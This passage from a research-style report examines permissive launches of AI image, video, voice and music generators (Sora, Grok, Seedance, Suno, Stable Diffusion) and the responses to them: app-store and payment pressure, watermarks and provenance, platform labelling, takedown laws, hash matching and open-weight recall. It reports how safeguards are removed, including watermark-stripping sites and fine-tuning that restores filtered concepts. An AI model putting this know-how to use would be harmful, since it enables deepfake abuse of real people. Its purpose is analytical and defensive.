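| Sora 2 | 30 September 2025 | Character limits, 3 October 2025 | 3 | Studios and talent agencies | Lawsuits and refusal of licences |
| Photo editing by Grok on X | 29 December 2025 | Paywall, 8 or 9 January 2026 | 10 or 11 | Victims, researchers, governments and Apple | Fines, national blocks and removal from app stores |
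| Seedance 2.0 | Second week of February 2026 | Some features switched off, date unclear | Unknown, though a promise came by 16 February | Studios and the actors' union | Lawsuits |

OpenAI's response to the studios was the quickest. The studios had strong legal claims and owned characters that OpenAI wanted to license, but OpenAI also only had to extend an existing filter. ElevenLabs acted almost as fast by adding a simple payment rule, though it faced no serious legal threat. A quick response may therefore reflect how easy the restriction was to add more than how strong the pressure was.

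The record labels look slow partly because they did not sue until June 2024. Udio restricted downloads about 16 months later, and Suno took more than two years. However, the labels were demanding new business arrangements, which a lawsuit can't produce in a few days, and they got more in return, including replacement models at Suno.

It is harder to say whose pressure led X to act. The Associated Press article on OPB's site presents the paywall as a response to the bans in Indonesia and Malaysia and to investigations elsewhere. But the bans began on 10 and 11 January, after the paywall and before the filter of 14 January, so of the two restrictions they could have prompted only the filter. Many people were pressing X at once, and the dates can't show whose pressure mattered most.

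These six cases also can't show how common permissive launches are. They became well known because people objected, while companies that launch with sensible limits and permissive products that nobody uses rarely make the news. To measure how often the strategy occurs or pays, researchers would need a list of generator launches chosen without regard to what happened next.

### App stores and payment companies

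Apple put private pressure on xAI while governments were still opening investigations. Three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, arguing that inaction would make a "mockery" of the stores' rules, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office. Apple's reply of 30 January 2026 became public months later through NBC News. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes the steps:

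1. Apple found that both apps broke its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content.
2. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough".
3. It judged that a revised version of X had largely solved the problem, but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
4. It approved a later version of Grok.

Apple could do this quickly because it reviews app updates before customers get them and can reject one without a court's permission. In the model's terms, removal would reduce G at once, with no discount for delay. Apple was also unusual in rejecting a fix it thought inadequate, whereas the MPA could only write to ByteDance and ask for details. Despite Apple's review, NBC News found in April that Grok was still publicly generating sexualised images, including of actors and pop stars. Apple also has no control over what Grok does on its own website.

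Older cases suggest that pressure from app stores and payment companies can work within weeks. Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr from its App Store in November 2018 over child sexual abuse material, and about two weeks later Tumblr announced a ban on adult content. In December 2020, Mastercard and Visa stopped processing payments on Pornhub after a newspaper investigation into abusive videos. Within days, the site took down millions of videos from unverified users. Payment companies also pressed Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to restrict models made to depict real people.

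The power is blunt, though. Tumblr's ban also removed lawful art and discussion. In 2021 OnlyFans announced a ban on sexually explicit material, blaming banks, but dropped the plan within a week after its performers protested. A private company can make such decisions without hearing from the people affected. Some officials still want banks to do more. North Carolina's attorney general has demanded that banks and payment platforms stop people profiting from non-consensual sexual deepfakes, according to the state's Department of Justice.

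### Companies that waited, and one that closed

The model can explain why Google held back MusicLM in January 2023. Google already had billions of users, so a music experiment offered it little extra growth. YouTube depended on licences from the record companies that might have sued, while Suno had no existing business to endanger. Google could also pay a large judgment, so it had more to lose in a lawsuit.

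OpenAI's choices are harder to explain because it withheld general access to voice cloning but let Sora users generate other people's characters at launch. It probably treated them differently because cloned voices threatened elections and bank security, while Sora's characters mainly raised a copyright question that OpenAI could hope to settle with licences. The characters were also much of the app's appeal. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not explained the two decisions side by side. Neither a company-wide belief in early release nor a general fear of lawsuits would account for both.

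Sora also shows that a company can attract attention and still lose. The app had already dropped out of the App Store's top ranks before Disney agreed to the licence, according to TheWrap's *RIP Sora*. The permissive launch may have helped OpenAI win that licence, but it did not give the company a product worth keeping. In the model, G for Sora may have been close to zero or negative, even though millions of people tried it.

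### Regulatory entrepreneurship

"Regulatory Entrepreneurship", a 2017 article by the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, introduced that term for businesses that make changing the law a significant part of their plan. Uber and Airbnb are standard examples. Both launched where local rules were unclear or unfavourable, grew until a ban would annoy many voters, and asked customers to press officials for better rules.

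Suno partly fits this description. It built its product on a disputed reading of copyright law, and it wants a court to accept that training is fair use. OpenAI went further, asking the US government in March 2025 to protect AI companies' ability to train on copyrighted work. But OpenAI changed Sora within three days when the dispute over characters arose, and Suno bought licences while its case was still open. Uber customers could lobby the city council, which had the power to legalise the service, but Sora users who wanted Pikachu back needed the agreement of its owners, who had little reason to care how many users complained.

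Musk's companies have resisted European regulators, but Grok is a poor example of a product launched to get the law changed. xAI says it prohibits non-consensual explicit images, so it is not openly asking lawmakers to allow them. Within months of the scandal, the European Union banned systems that make such images.

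## Copies already in circulation

The European ban limits what companies may supply from now on, so it doesn't remove a picture that somebody posted in January 2026. Filters, paywalls and download caps have the same gap, because they act when a user asks a hosted service for something. Anyone who has saved a finished file can open it and post it again without the company's help, even after the company has changed its rules or closed the product. When OpenAI shut Sora in April 2026, the closure had no effect on the clips people had already put on TikTok or YouTube.

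Visible watermarks, hidden watermarks and provenance metadata can help with copies already in circulation, but only if the generator added them when it made the file. Removal on request and hash matching (comparing a file's fingerprint with a list of known ones) don't require this step, but someone has to find the file first.

### Marks that go in when the file is made

A visible watermark is usually a logo laid over the picture. OpenAI put one on Sora clips at launch, and ways to remove it appeared about five days later, according to No Film School's *Sora 2’s Watermark Can Be Removed*. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found half a dozen websites that offered removal, and all three that it tried worked. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), customers on the "pro" plan could download some videos without the logo, and the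 version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor the metadata.

The logo still had some use, because viewers need no software to see it and most people reposting a joke won't bother to remove it. But viewers may come to rely on it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI material that has no label.

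A hidden watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a detector can find. Suppose the pattern carries 100 bits, each a 0 or a 1. In an unmarked picture, each bit would match about half the time by luck, and the chance of 80 or more matching is less than one in a billion. A marked picture can therefore lose a fifth of its pattern to compression and still give a nearly certain result. In five tests by NewsGuard, Google's Gemini recognised Google's AI images every time after the visible mark was gone.

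But each company's detector generally looks for only that company's pattern, and the public may not have access to it. OpenAI kept its detector for Sora videos internal. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, found detectors for six of thirteen AI companies and fooled all but one of them. A detector would also name the wrong source if someone moved a watermark from one file to another, which *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes as difficult but not impossible.

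Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file. Under the C2PA standard, the generator notes which system made the file, computes a fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a secret key. Software can then tell if someone has altered the record or the content. But the signature can't keep the record attached, and a missing record isn't suspicious, since most files never had one. A hidden watermark can help by pointing to a stored copy of the record.

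*Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) covers 19 commercial video models, 18 of which attached metadata to their output. Eight used C2PA and ten used a Chinese national standard. But in a small follow-up test, routine conversion of the video file destroyed the C2PA record in all four clips, three from Seedance and one from FLUX.3.

### What social networks do with the marks

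A mark in the file does little for viewers unless the social network reads it and shows a label. In October 2025, the Washington Post posted one Sora clip to eight platforms. All eight stripped the metadata, and only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description viewers had to open. Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reported a much larger test that month, and Indicator repeated the test for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their own test in September 2026.

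| Test | Material | What the platforms labelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora clip on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, posted to five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten AI tools, in 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 (61%): Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

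The trend looks upward, but the tests used different generators and platforms, and individual results vary. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in March, but in September it did not label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

All four tests used fresh files, which are the easiest case. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the platforms for words such as "flood" and "war" and examined a sample of the posts by hand. Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes they found this way had a platform label. The median view count across all the deepfakes in their sample was 160,000.

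Files also lose their marks as people share them. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files and downloaded them again, most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could read. Someone who saves a clip from a feed and reposts it therefore often has less information than the first poster had. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own labels into downloaded files.

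Platforms can also label old posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on posts from earlier years. In May 2026 YouTube introduced an internal detection system, though it has published few details. YouTube lets creators remove a label based only on this system, presumably because the system makes mistakes.

### The European marking rule

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. It is too early to know how well companies comply.

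The rule governs how companies make files, so it doesn't affect files made earlier. A separate duty to visibly disclose deepfakes applies to users of the generators but, like the nudification ban, exempts private users, who probably post a large share of deepfakes. Article 50 doesn't directly require social networks to preserve other companies' marks. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels among the measures very large platforms can take against serious risks, but doesn't require them.

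Even perfect labelling would only help viewers decide what to believe. A label saying that AI made the picture does very little for someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her.

### Removal on request

Whether a platform removes an intimate image has depended heavily on how the victim reports it. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers uploaded 50 AI-made nude images of fictional people to X, then reported half as copyright infringement and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. Copyright law gave X a reason to act quickly, and no comparable American law covered intimate images at the time.

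Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms that mainly host users' material to remove a non-consensual intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request. The person in the picture, or someone authorised to act for them, must sign the request, identify the image, state in good faith that its publication was not consensual and give contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The law firm Orrick notes in its guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that nobody has defined "reasonable efforts". Branum (2025) had warned in *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* that such ambiguities leave technology companies wide latitude.

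The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. It can seek up to $53,088 per violation, and it opened a complaints website on the first day (FTC, 2026). It soon sent warning letters to twelve companies that offer nudification tools, because they seemed to have no way for victims to request removal. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, still invites complaints. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the rule.

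Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment since the duty took effect, so there is no good figure for how quickly platforms now comply. Even full compliance may be too slow for a picture that spreads fast. For example, a hypothetical post whose hourly views halve every 12 hours gets about 94% of all its views in the first 48 hours. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for illegal content generally. The researchers measured removal delays on five large platforms in Europe and simulated how posts spread. In the simulations, removal within hours cut exposure substantially, but removal after delays as long as those measured did not.

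The deadline for removal also starts only when the victim reports the image. The 13 victims interviewed for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) described reporting systems as hostile, opaque and ineffective. People can copy an image and upload it again after the first offender has lost interest. The interviews can't show how common this is, but they show why removing one post may do very little to stop an image circulating.

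### Matching fingerprints

Hash matching is meant to stop people from uploading the same picture again. Software reduces each picture to a short string of numbers, called a hash, and the platform compares every new upload's hash with a list of hashes of known abusive images. An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms often use perceptual hashes, which record the rough pattern of light and dark. PDQ, a method that Meta published, gives each picture a 256-bit hash, and a common setting treats two pictures as the same if their hashes differ by no more than 31 bits. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

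StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets people create a hash of a picture on their own device, without sending the picture to anyone. Someone whose former partner is threatening to publish a picture can use the service to have participating platforms block it before anyone posts it. But this requires a copy of the picture, and many people first learn of a fake when it is already public.

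Ofcom decided in May 2026 to recommend hash matching for intimate images, and the measure took effect on 30 September. Ofcom (2026) warned, as it opened an enforcement programme, that services that don't use hash matching must show that they curb the images by equally effective means. According to the UK government's *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, the measure applies where the risk of this abuse is medium or high, and it covers some small services and search engines. Ofcom plans to consult by the end of the year on how its codes should reflect a new British rule requiring removal within 48 hours.

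Hash matching fails when the picture is new. If ten people ask a generator to undress the same woman, they get ten different pictures, and a hash of the first won't reliably catch the others. Private messages are another gap. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* names instant messaging as a sector at particularly high risk, but British law doesn't let Ofcom's codes recommend automatic scanning of private messages. The operators of sites that exist to host abusive pictures also don't want to check them against a hash list.

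### False claims and over-removal

Civil society groups warned Congress that people would abuse a fast removal rule, according to Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*. The incentives favor removal. A platform risks a fine if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith, according to Mondaq. Copyright law lets uploaders contest removals and allows lawsuits over knowingly false notices, but the Take It Down Act has neither provision. Someone could use the Act against an adult performer's lawful work or a news photograph. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to use the law himself.

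Supporters can reply that the Act covers only intimate images and requires a signed request, so a platform can refuse a politician who merely dislikes a cartoon. A platform can also restore a lawful photograph it removed by mistake, but it can't recall a fake from everyone who saw or saved it. This is a good argument for removing an apparent nude of a private person before checking it, but a weaker one for removing news pictures, which may matter most on the day they appear.

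Li Qiwei, a University of Michigan researcher who worked on the X experiment, worries about "what else might come down along with it", although the experiment suggests to her team that legal pressure makes platforms act, as the University of Michigan School of Information's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* reports. Techdirt's proposal that platforms add these requests to their transparency reports seems sensible. If platforms published how many requests they received and rejected, outsiders could begin to see how common false claims are.

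### What victims get

People depicted in deepfakes still have to find the copies. In *Taking down my deepfakes isn’t enough*, the American media personality Paris Hilton (2026) reports that she has found more than 105,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of herself with the help of the technology company Loti, and that sites have removed more than 74,000. That leaves up to about 30,000 online, even though she has money and a specialist company's help. Hilton is Loti's chief advocacy officer and so has an interest in promoting its service, but she argues that removal doesn't undo the humiliation or the downloads. She wants the House of Representatives to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate approved unanimously in January 2026 and which would let victims sue those responsible.

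OpenAI's closure of Sora drew a similar complaint. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, was glad the app was gone but angry that the change seemed to be made for business reasons rather than because of harm. "The consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone," he said in Field (2026), *Why OpenAI killed Sora*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which republished part of the article, described the complaint as being about a lack of redress.

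OpenAI can't delete files from other websites, so it could not have offered complete redress. But it could have opened its internal system for recognising Sora videos to people who appeared in them, or given other platforms the hashes of videos whose subjects had withdrawn permission. In its statement to Field, OpenAI discussed the shutdown and the research team's next work, on robotics.

### What can be contained

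Files that stay on a hosted service, such as the songs on Udio, are the easiest to contain. Once a user downloads a song from Suno, the company depends on distributors and streaming services to refuse it, and they have good reason to do so only if the song infringes or breaks their rules.

A victim who finds a single fake intimate image early can contain it fairly well on mainstream platforms. She can report it in the United States, add its hash to StopNCII's list, and expect large services to block close copies. These steps won't remove it from private chats or from sites regulators can't reach, but they can keep it from most people who know her.

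Clips that millions of people have seen mostly can't be contained. Studios could send copyright notices over the Seedance clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, but users can edit and repost it faster than anyone can report each version, and few platforms would treat a fake fight as an emergency. Audio played over the phone is even harder to contain, because the voters who heard the fake Biden call had no file to check or report.

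The worst case is when many users target the same person at once, as happened on X, because each new edit needs its own report or hash. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) proposes, among other remedies, a way for platforms to identify repeated targeting of the same person. A platform could do that by matching the person's face instead of the file, but it would have to scan the faces in everyone's pictures, and some victims would object to that too.

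## Open weights that cannot be recalled

Hash matching and face matching work on finished pictures, but anyone who keeps a copy of a model's published weights can go on making new ones.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain that a developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to see how people use the model and to trace misuse, as well as the power to tighten its limits later. The developer also can't make the model private again, whereas a company that hosts a model can still publish the weights whenever it likes. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to be more cautious about what a model can do before releasing its weights. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks.

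Users can remove the safeguards that come with a downloadable model, and restrictions added in a later version affect only people who switch to it.

### Stable Diffusion since 2022

The Stable Diffusion case explains why people still use models from 2022 and 2023. Stability AI released the first version in August 2022, after training it on part of LAION-5B, LAION's list of image links, with little filtering of sexual images. In November it released version 2.0, using LAION's filter to remove adult images from the training data. Users complained on Reddit that the new version was bad at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles.

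*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts the fine-tuned variants of each generation on Civitai, the main site for sharing them. The last column below follows from the paper's published ratios.

| Generation | First release | Variants tagged as adult | Other variants, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | 37,075 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | November 2022 | 186 | 900 |
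| SDXL | July 2023 | 19,015 | 28,000 |

Most people who build variants ignored the stricter version 2, which had to compete with version 1, a free model already on people's computers. Version 2 attracted about half a percent as many adult variants as version 1, and only about 1% as many variants of every other kind. A fairer measure of the filter is the adult share of all variants, which fell from about a third to a sixth. Other changes to the model may explain some of that drop, as Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge. Stability AI seems to have gone back to less filtered data for SDXL, where the adult share is about 41%, though it gave no details in the model's technical report.

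In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the training dataset LAION-5B. 404 Media (2024) reported more than 3,000 suspected instances, about a third of which outsiders had validated. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

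Cleaning the list did not change the models that companies had already trained from it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said of an older Stable Diffusion model that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download" (Fortune, 2023). At the end of August 2024, the AI company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

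After Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, other people's copies stayed online. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that the model was still getting more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face around the start of 2025, several months after the withdrawal. Software that fetches the model automatically probably accounts for some of these downloads, but the withdrawal hadn't interrupted that software either.

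The best recent evidence of which models abusers use is in Cui, Wu and Zhang's *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026). They collected 24,105 sexual fakes from an anonymous message board over 41 days, ending on 8 March 2026, and used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each one. It attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to Stable Diffusion and SDXL, and 15.3% to Flux, an open image model from Black Forest Labs. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open video model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The detector can't reliably identify the model behind an edited photograph, so these figures leave out pictures in which someone had changed only the clothing.

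### Variants aimed at real people

To find out how many fine-tuned variants were made to imitate particular people, Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute collected the public record of every variant on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to the end of 2024. They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. They read names, tags and descriptions but never ran a variant, to avoid making deepfakes themselves.

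They then reviewed by hand 15,349 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux variants from Civitai and Hugging Face. They classified about 2,080 as imitating an identifiable person, and 96% of these targeted women. Among Flux variants, 29% imitated real people, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion variants, so the release of Flux in August 2024 seems to have made the practice more attractive.

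Of the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" variants, 97 depicted women, mostly actors and musicians. The tag also covered people who were hardly famous. More than a thousand variants carried an Instagram tag, and one person they depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers.

A model variant that generates an actor's face can be used for parody, and downloading one doesn't mean making a sexual picture with it. Uploaders had tagged only 14.5% of the variants "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those tags. The count also misses variants that people made of acquaintances and kept private.

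The total looks sound. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined 221,304 add-ons on Civitai as of January 2025 and found that about 15%, or some 33,000, imitated particular individuals.

### Civitai's ban and where the files went

Before 2025, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but not the model variants that could produce them, so uploaders mostly stayed within the rules if their sample images weren't suggestive. Payment companies forced Civitai to change its rules in April 2025. It banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people earning money from material that showed real people, and made that material harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor a month later.

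On 22 May 2025, two and a half years after the site opened, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images based on real people, including harmless ones. The ban covered even fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. The company wrote that talks with specialist payment firms depended on the change, and it also cited the Take It Down Act, signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. It hoped to restore some of the variants once it could verify consent.

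Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their files, and other users saved as many as they could in that time. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people and that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. That is about a tenth, but the count includes only files a reporter could match to a list of deleted ones. Kamachee and colleagues note that some stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite removal requests.

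*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, September 2026), a much larger census, found 23,947 image models and variants across eight sites, all openly advertising something the major sites prohibit or restrict. About 12% were still available after their original host banned them. The largest movement came on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, when a large number of variants from Civitai appeared on an archive that publishes no content policy. New uploads of this kind to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

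These figures cover much more than deepfakes because Wang and colleagues counted anything the sites' own policies restrict. Most of the entries concern adult content or copyrighted characters, and only 935 imitate real people. The survival rate is higher for the variants that abusers share. Cui and colleagues examined the sexual variants linked on the message board, nearly all of them on one archive. The original site had deleted 63% of those at least once, and all of them could still be downloaded.

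Researchers disagree somewhat about what the ban achieved. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a forum user who complained in August 2025 about having to make new celebrity variants privately and being unable to find two others. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that activity moved between sites after the new laws and closures of 2025, with no evidence of an overall slowdown. These findings are compatible, since a ban can inconvenience people without stopping a committed group. Forum activity is also a poor measure of how many beginners looked for a variant on Civitai, found nothing and gave up.

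### VibeVoice

Microsoft withdrew an open speech model much faster, but copies of it survived too. On 25 August 2025 it published VibeVoice, which turns a script into a long conversation between up to four synthetic speakers. By 4 September users had made a backup because the original had disappeared. The next day, Microsoft (2025) wrote in the project's log that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the speech code. It did not describe the misuse.

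In a different wording, preserved in one surviving copy of the project, Microsoft says it has disabled the page until it is confident that out-of-scope use "is no longer possible". Microsoft could never have met that condition for files that other people already had. A version of the large model, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, was still available for download in August 2026.

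In December 2025, Microsoft published a smaller VibeVoice model for real-time speech, with a set of ready-made speakers. Restricting the voices this way was sensible, but anyone who preferred the August model could keep it. Microsoft also had reason to expect the misuse, because it had withheld its voice system VALL-E more than two years earlier.

### Open video and music models

No open video or music model seems to have gone through a withdrawal like VibeVoice's. Developers of open video models have mostly not intervened after release. Kamachee and colleagues identified ten popular model families and searched Reddit, Civitai and an archive for each. Wan accounted for 62% of the adult results on Civitai and the archive, and 41% of the other results.

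Alibaba says it filtered Wan's training data for inappropriate content, but its technical report devotes only one sentence to the subject. Most of the other nine developers published nothing about filtering. None reported testing what their model could do after users had trained it further, although much of the misuse happens this way. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and got one short reply.

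The nearest music case is Stable Audio Open, a sound generator whose weights Stability AI published. It came under a new use policy in July 2025, but the policy's main addition was a ban on sexually explicit material, which has little to do with music. The problem Suno and Udio faced would be harder to solve with open weights. Suno could offer to retire its old models as part of a settlement with Warner, but a company that had published its weights could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

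### What still works after release

Rules on hosting sites have the clearest effect, because most people get models from a few places. A site can delete a variant, ban its uploader and refuse later copies. Uploading is also concentrated, and one account uploaded 975 of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted. But a site's rules apply only on that site. Moon (2026), in Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, reported in July that researchers had found most of the site's models would generate such deepfakes. That can't be true of Hugging Face as a whole, since most of its models don't make pictures, but it suggests that the site's policing is weak.

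Pressure from payment companies can reach several sites at once. It also led Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai, to restrict adult and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) recommends stricter regulation of payment firms, model hosts and file-sharing services, because the forums depend on them. But payment pressure can be blunt, as Civitai's rule shows, and it has little effect on an archive that sells nothing.

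Search engines could also make the files harder to find. Kamachee and colleagues cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is a little optimistic, because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it, whereas deepfake makers have no lawful substitute. But many perpetrators are teenagers with few technical skills, and some would probably give up.

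Licences restrict businesses effectively but barely restrict individuals. When Stability AI's ban on explicit material took effect, Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would stop running the affected models on its generator and remove fewer than 6,000 images. Civitai also blocked 563 variants on the generator, but people could still download them and run them at home. The policy did not cover Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, the two models people had used most to make explicit material.

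A non-commercial licence has the same weakness. Black Forest Labs published the most popular version of Flux under one, which lets it demand payment from a company that builds an app on the model. But someone who makes fake nudes of a colleague for fun isn't breaking the non-commercial term. Even when a licence explicitly bans abuse, the developer can enforce the ban only if it learns of the abuse. The licence for Stable Video Diffusion, Stability AI's open video model, prohibits non-consensual intimate images, yet Kamachee and colleagues found that the model was disproportionately popular in adult communities.

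Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the European nudification ban both cover some fine-tuned variants. In April 2025, Arkansas went further and allowed its attorney general to sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes if the generator lacked "reasonable safeguards".

These bans will help celebrities most. Cui and colleagues found that 98.6% of the sexual variants made to depict a particular person targeted famous women. But 55.8% of the fakes on the message board showed people who weren't famous, and current tools can work from one ordinary photograph without a special variant. A general-purpose model is much harder to ban because it can use the same ability to restore old family pictures.

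### Filtering before release

A developer that can't add limits later has more reason to build them into the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts safeguards into five stages, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Data filtering gets the most attention because a model can't immediately reproduce material it wasn't trained on.

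The most encouraging result comes from text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose developers removed material about dangerous biology from the data before training. The models withstood 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore that knowledge, using 300 million tokens (fragments of text). They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The researchers ask whether this is enough, since that depends on how much money and patience an attacker has.

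*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests the proposal that developers should remove all pictures of children from training data, so that a model can't combine childhood with adult material. It compares more than 20 automated methods of finding such pictures. The best found 94%, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions.

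Creţu and colleagues trained models on filtered data and, for legal and ethical reasons, tested them with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Users needed at most 12 attempts to generate one. The researchers concluded that filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open ones, because further training can restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering. Filtering also harmed ordinary use, as the models generated playgrounds poorly and their pictures of women and mothers changed.

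The difference is probably how much the model has to relearn. Dangerous biology is a large body of connected facts, while a model may need only a modest set of pictures to relearn a visual concept. Image developers can still make abuse slower and less convenient, as version 2 of Stable Diffusion suggests, but they shouldn't promise more. Newer methods try to make relearning harder, and Kamachee and colleagues cite one that withstood 2,500 steps of training on explicit images.

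*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends judging an open model by what it can do after someone has deliberately trained it for harm. A developer could run that test before publishing the weights, and offer the model only as a hosted service if the result is bad.

### Open weights or easy hosted tools

Publishing weights still has important benefits. People can run an open model on their own computers without sending private photographs to a company. Researchers can examine it directly, and small firms can build products without asking a larger competitor for permission. Tse and colleagues note that communities can adapt open models to languages that big developers neglect. The Singapore document warns that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate a lot of power.

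Openness also helps people find harm. Stanford researchers could find the abuse images in LAION-5B because LAION had published its list. Kamachee and colleagues accept much of this. They don't want to ban powerful open models, and argue that developers and hosting sites could prevent a good deal of abuse without a ban.

Whether open weights are the main source of harm depends on what one counts. Most of the material on the message board was made with open models. But the board's 24,105 fakes in 41 days come to about 590 a day, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok, a hosted service, produced more than 270,000 sexualised images a day. The comparison is rough, because the two counts use different definitions and the board is only one of many places. Still, it seems very unlikely that better counting would close a gap that large.

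The explanation is mostly convenience. Cui and colleagues describe a board where people who generally lack the skill to make fakes ask a small group of others to make them, and one member made 780. Grok's users could make fakes without asking anyone else.

The two sources of harm also overlap, because many nudification sites are hosted services built on open weights. Wang and colleagues found two companies offering online access to 3,930 of the variants in their census, so a customer could use them without installing anything. Regulators can shut down these services or make them add filters, much as they can with Grok. That would probably stop more people than any measure aimed at the files, but it wouldn't affect the member who made 780 fakes if he or she runs the models at home.

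## How the pattern changes what firms, users and lawmakers accept

The software for making a sexual fake of a colleague is free, but most people who could use it never do. Many don't want to, some fear the police, and others expect people they know to be disgusted. Critics of permissive launches worry that the fear of causing disgust holds fewer people back when millions see strangers making such fakes.

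### What a change in a norm would look like

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri says a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it if two conditions hold. They must expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm in this sense, because people would do it even if everybody else stopped.

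Behaviour alone can't show whether a norm has changed. People may respect a rule in public and break it in private, and when everyone obeys a prohibition there are no violations to observe. Opinion polls can also miss a change, because they usually record what a person thinks is right, while a norm depends on what that person believes everyone else thinks.

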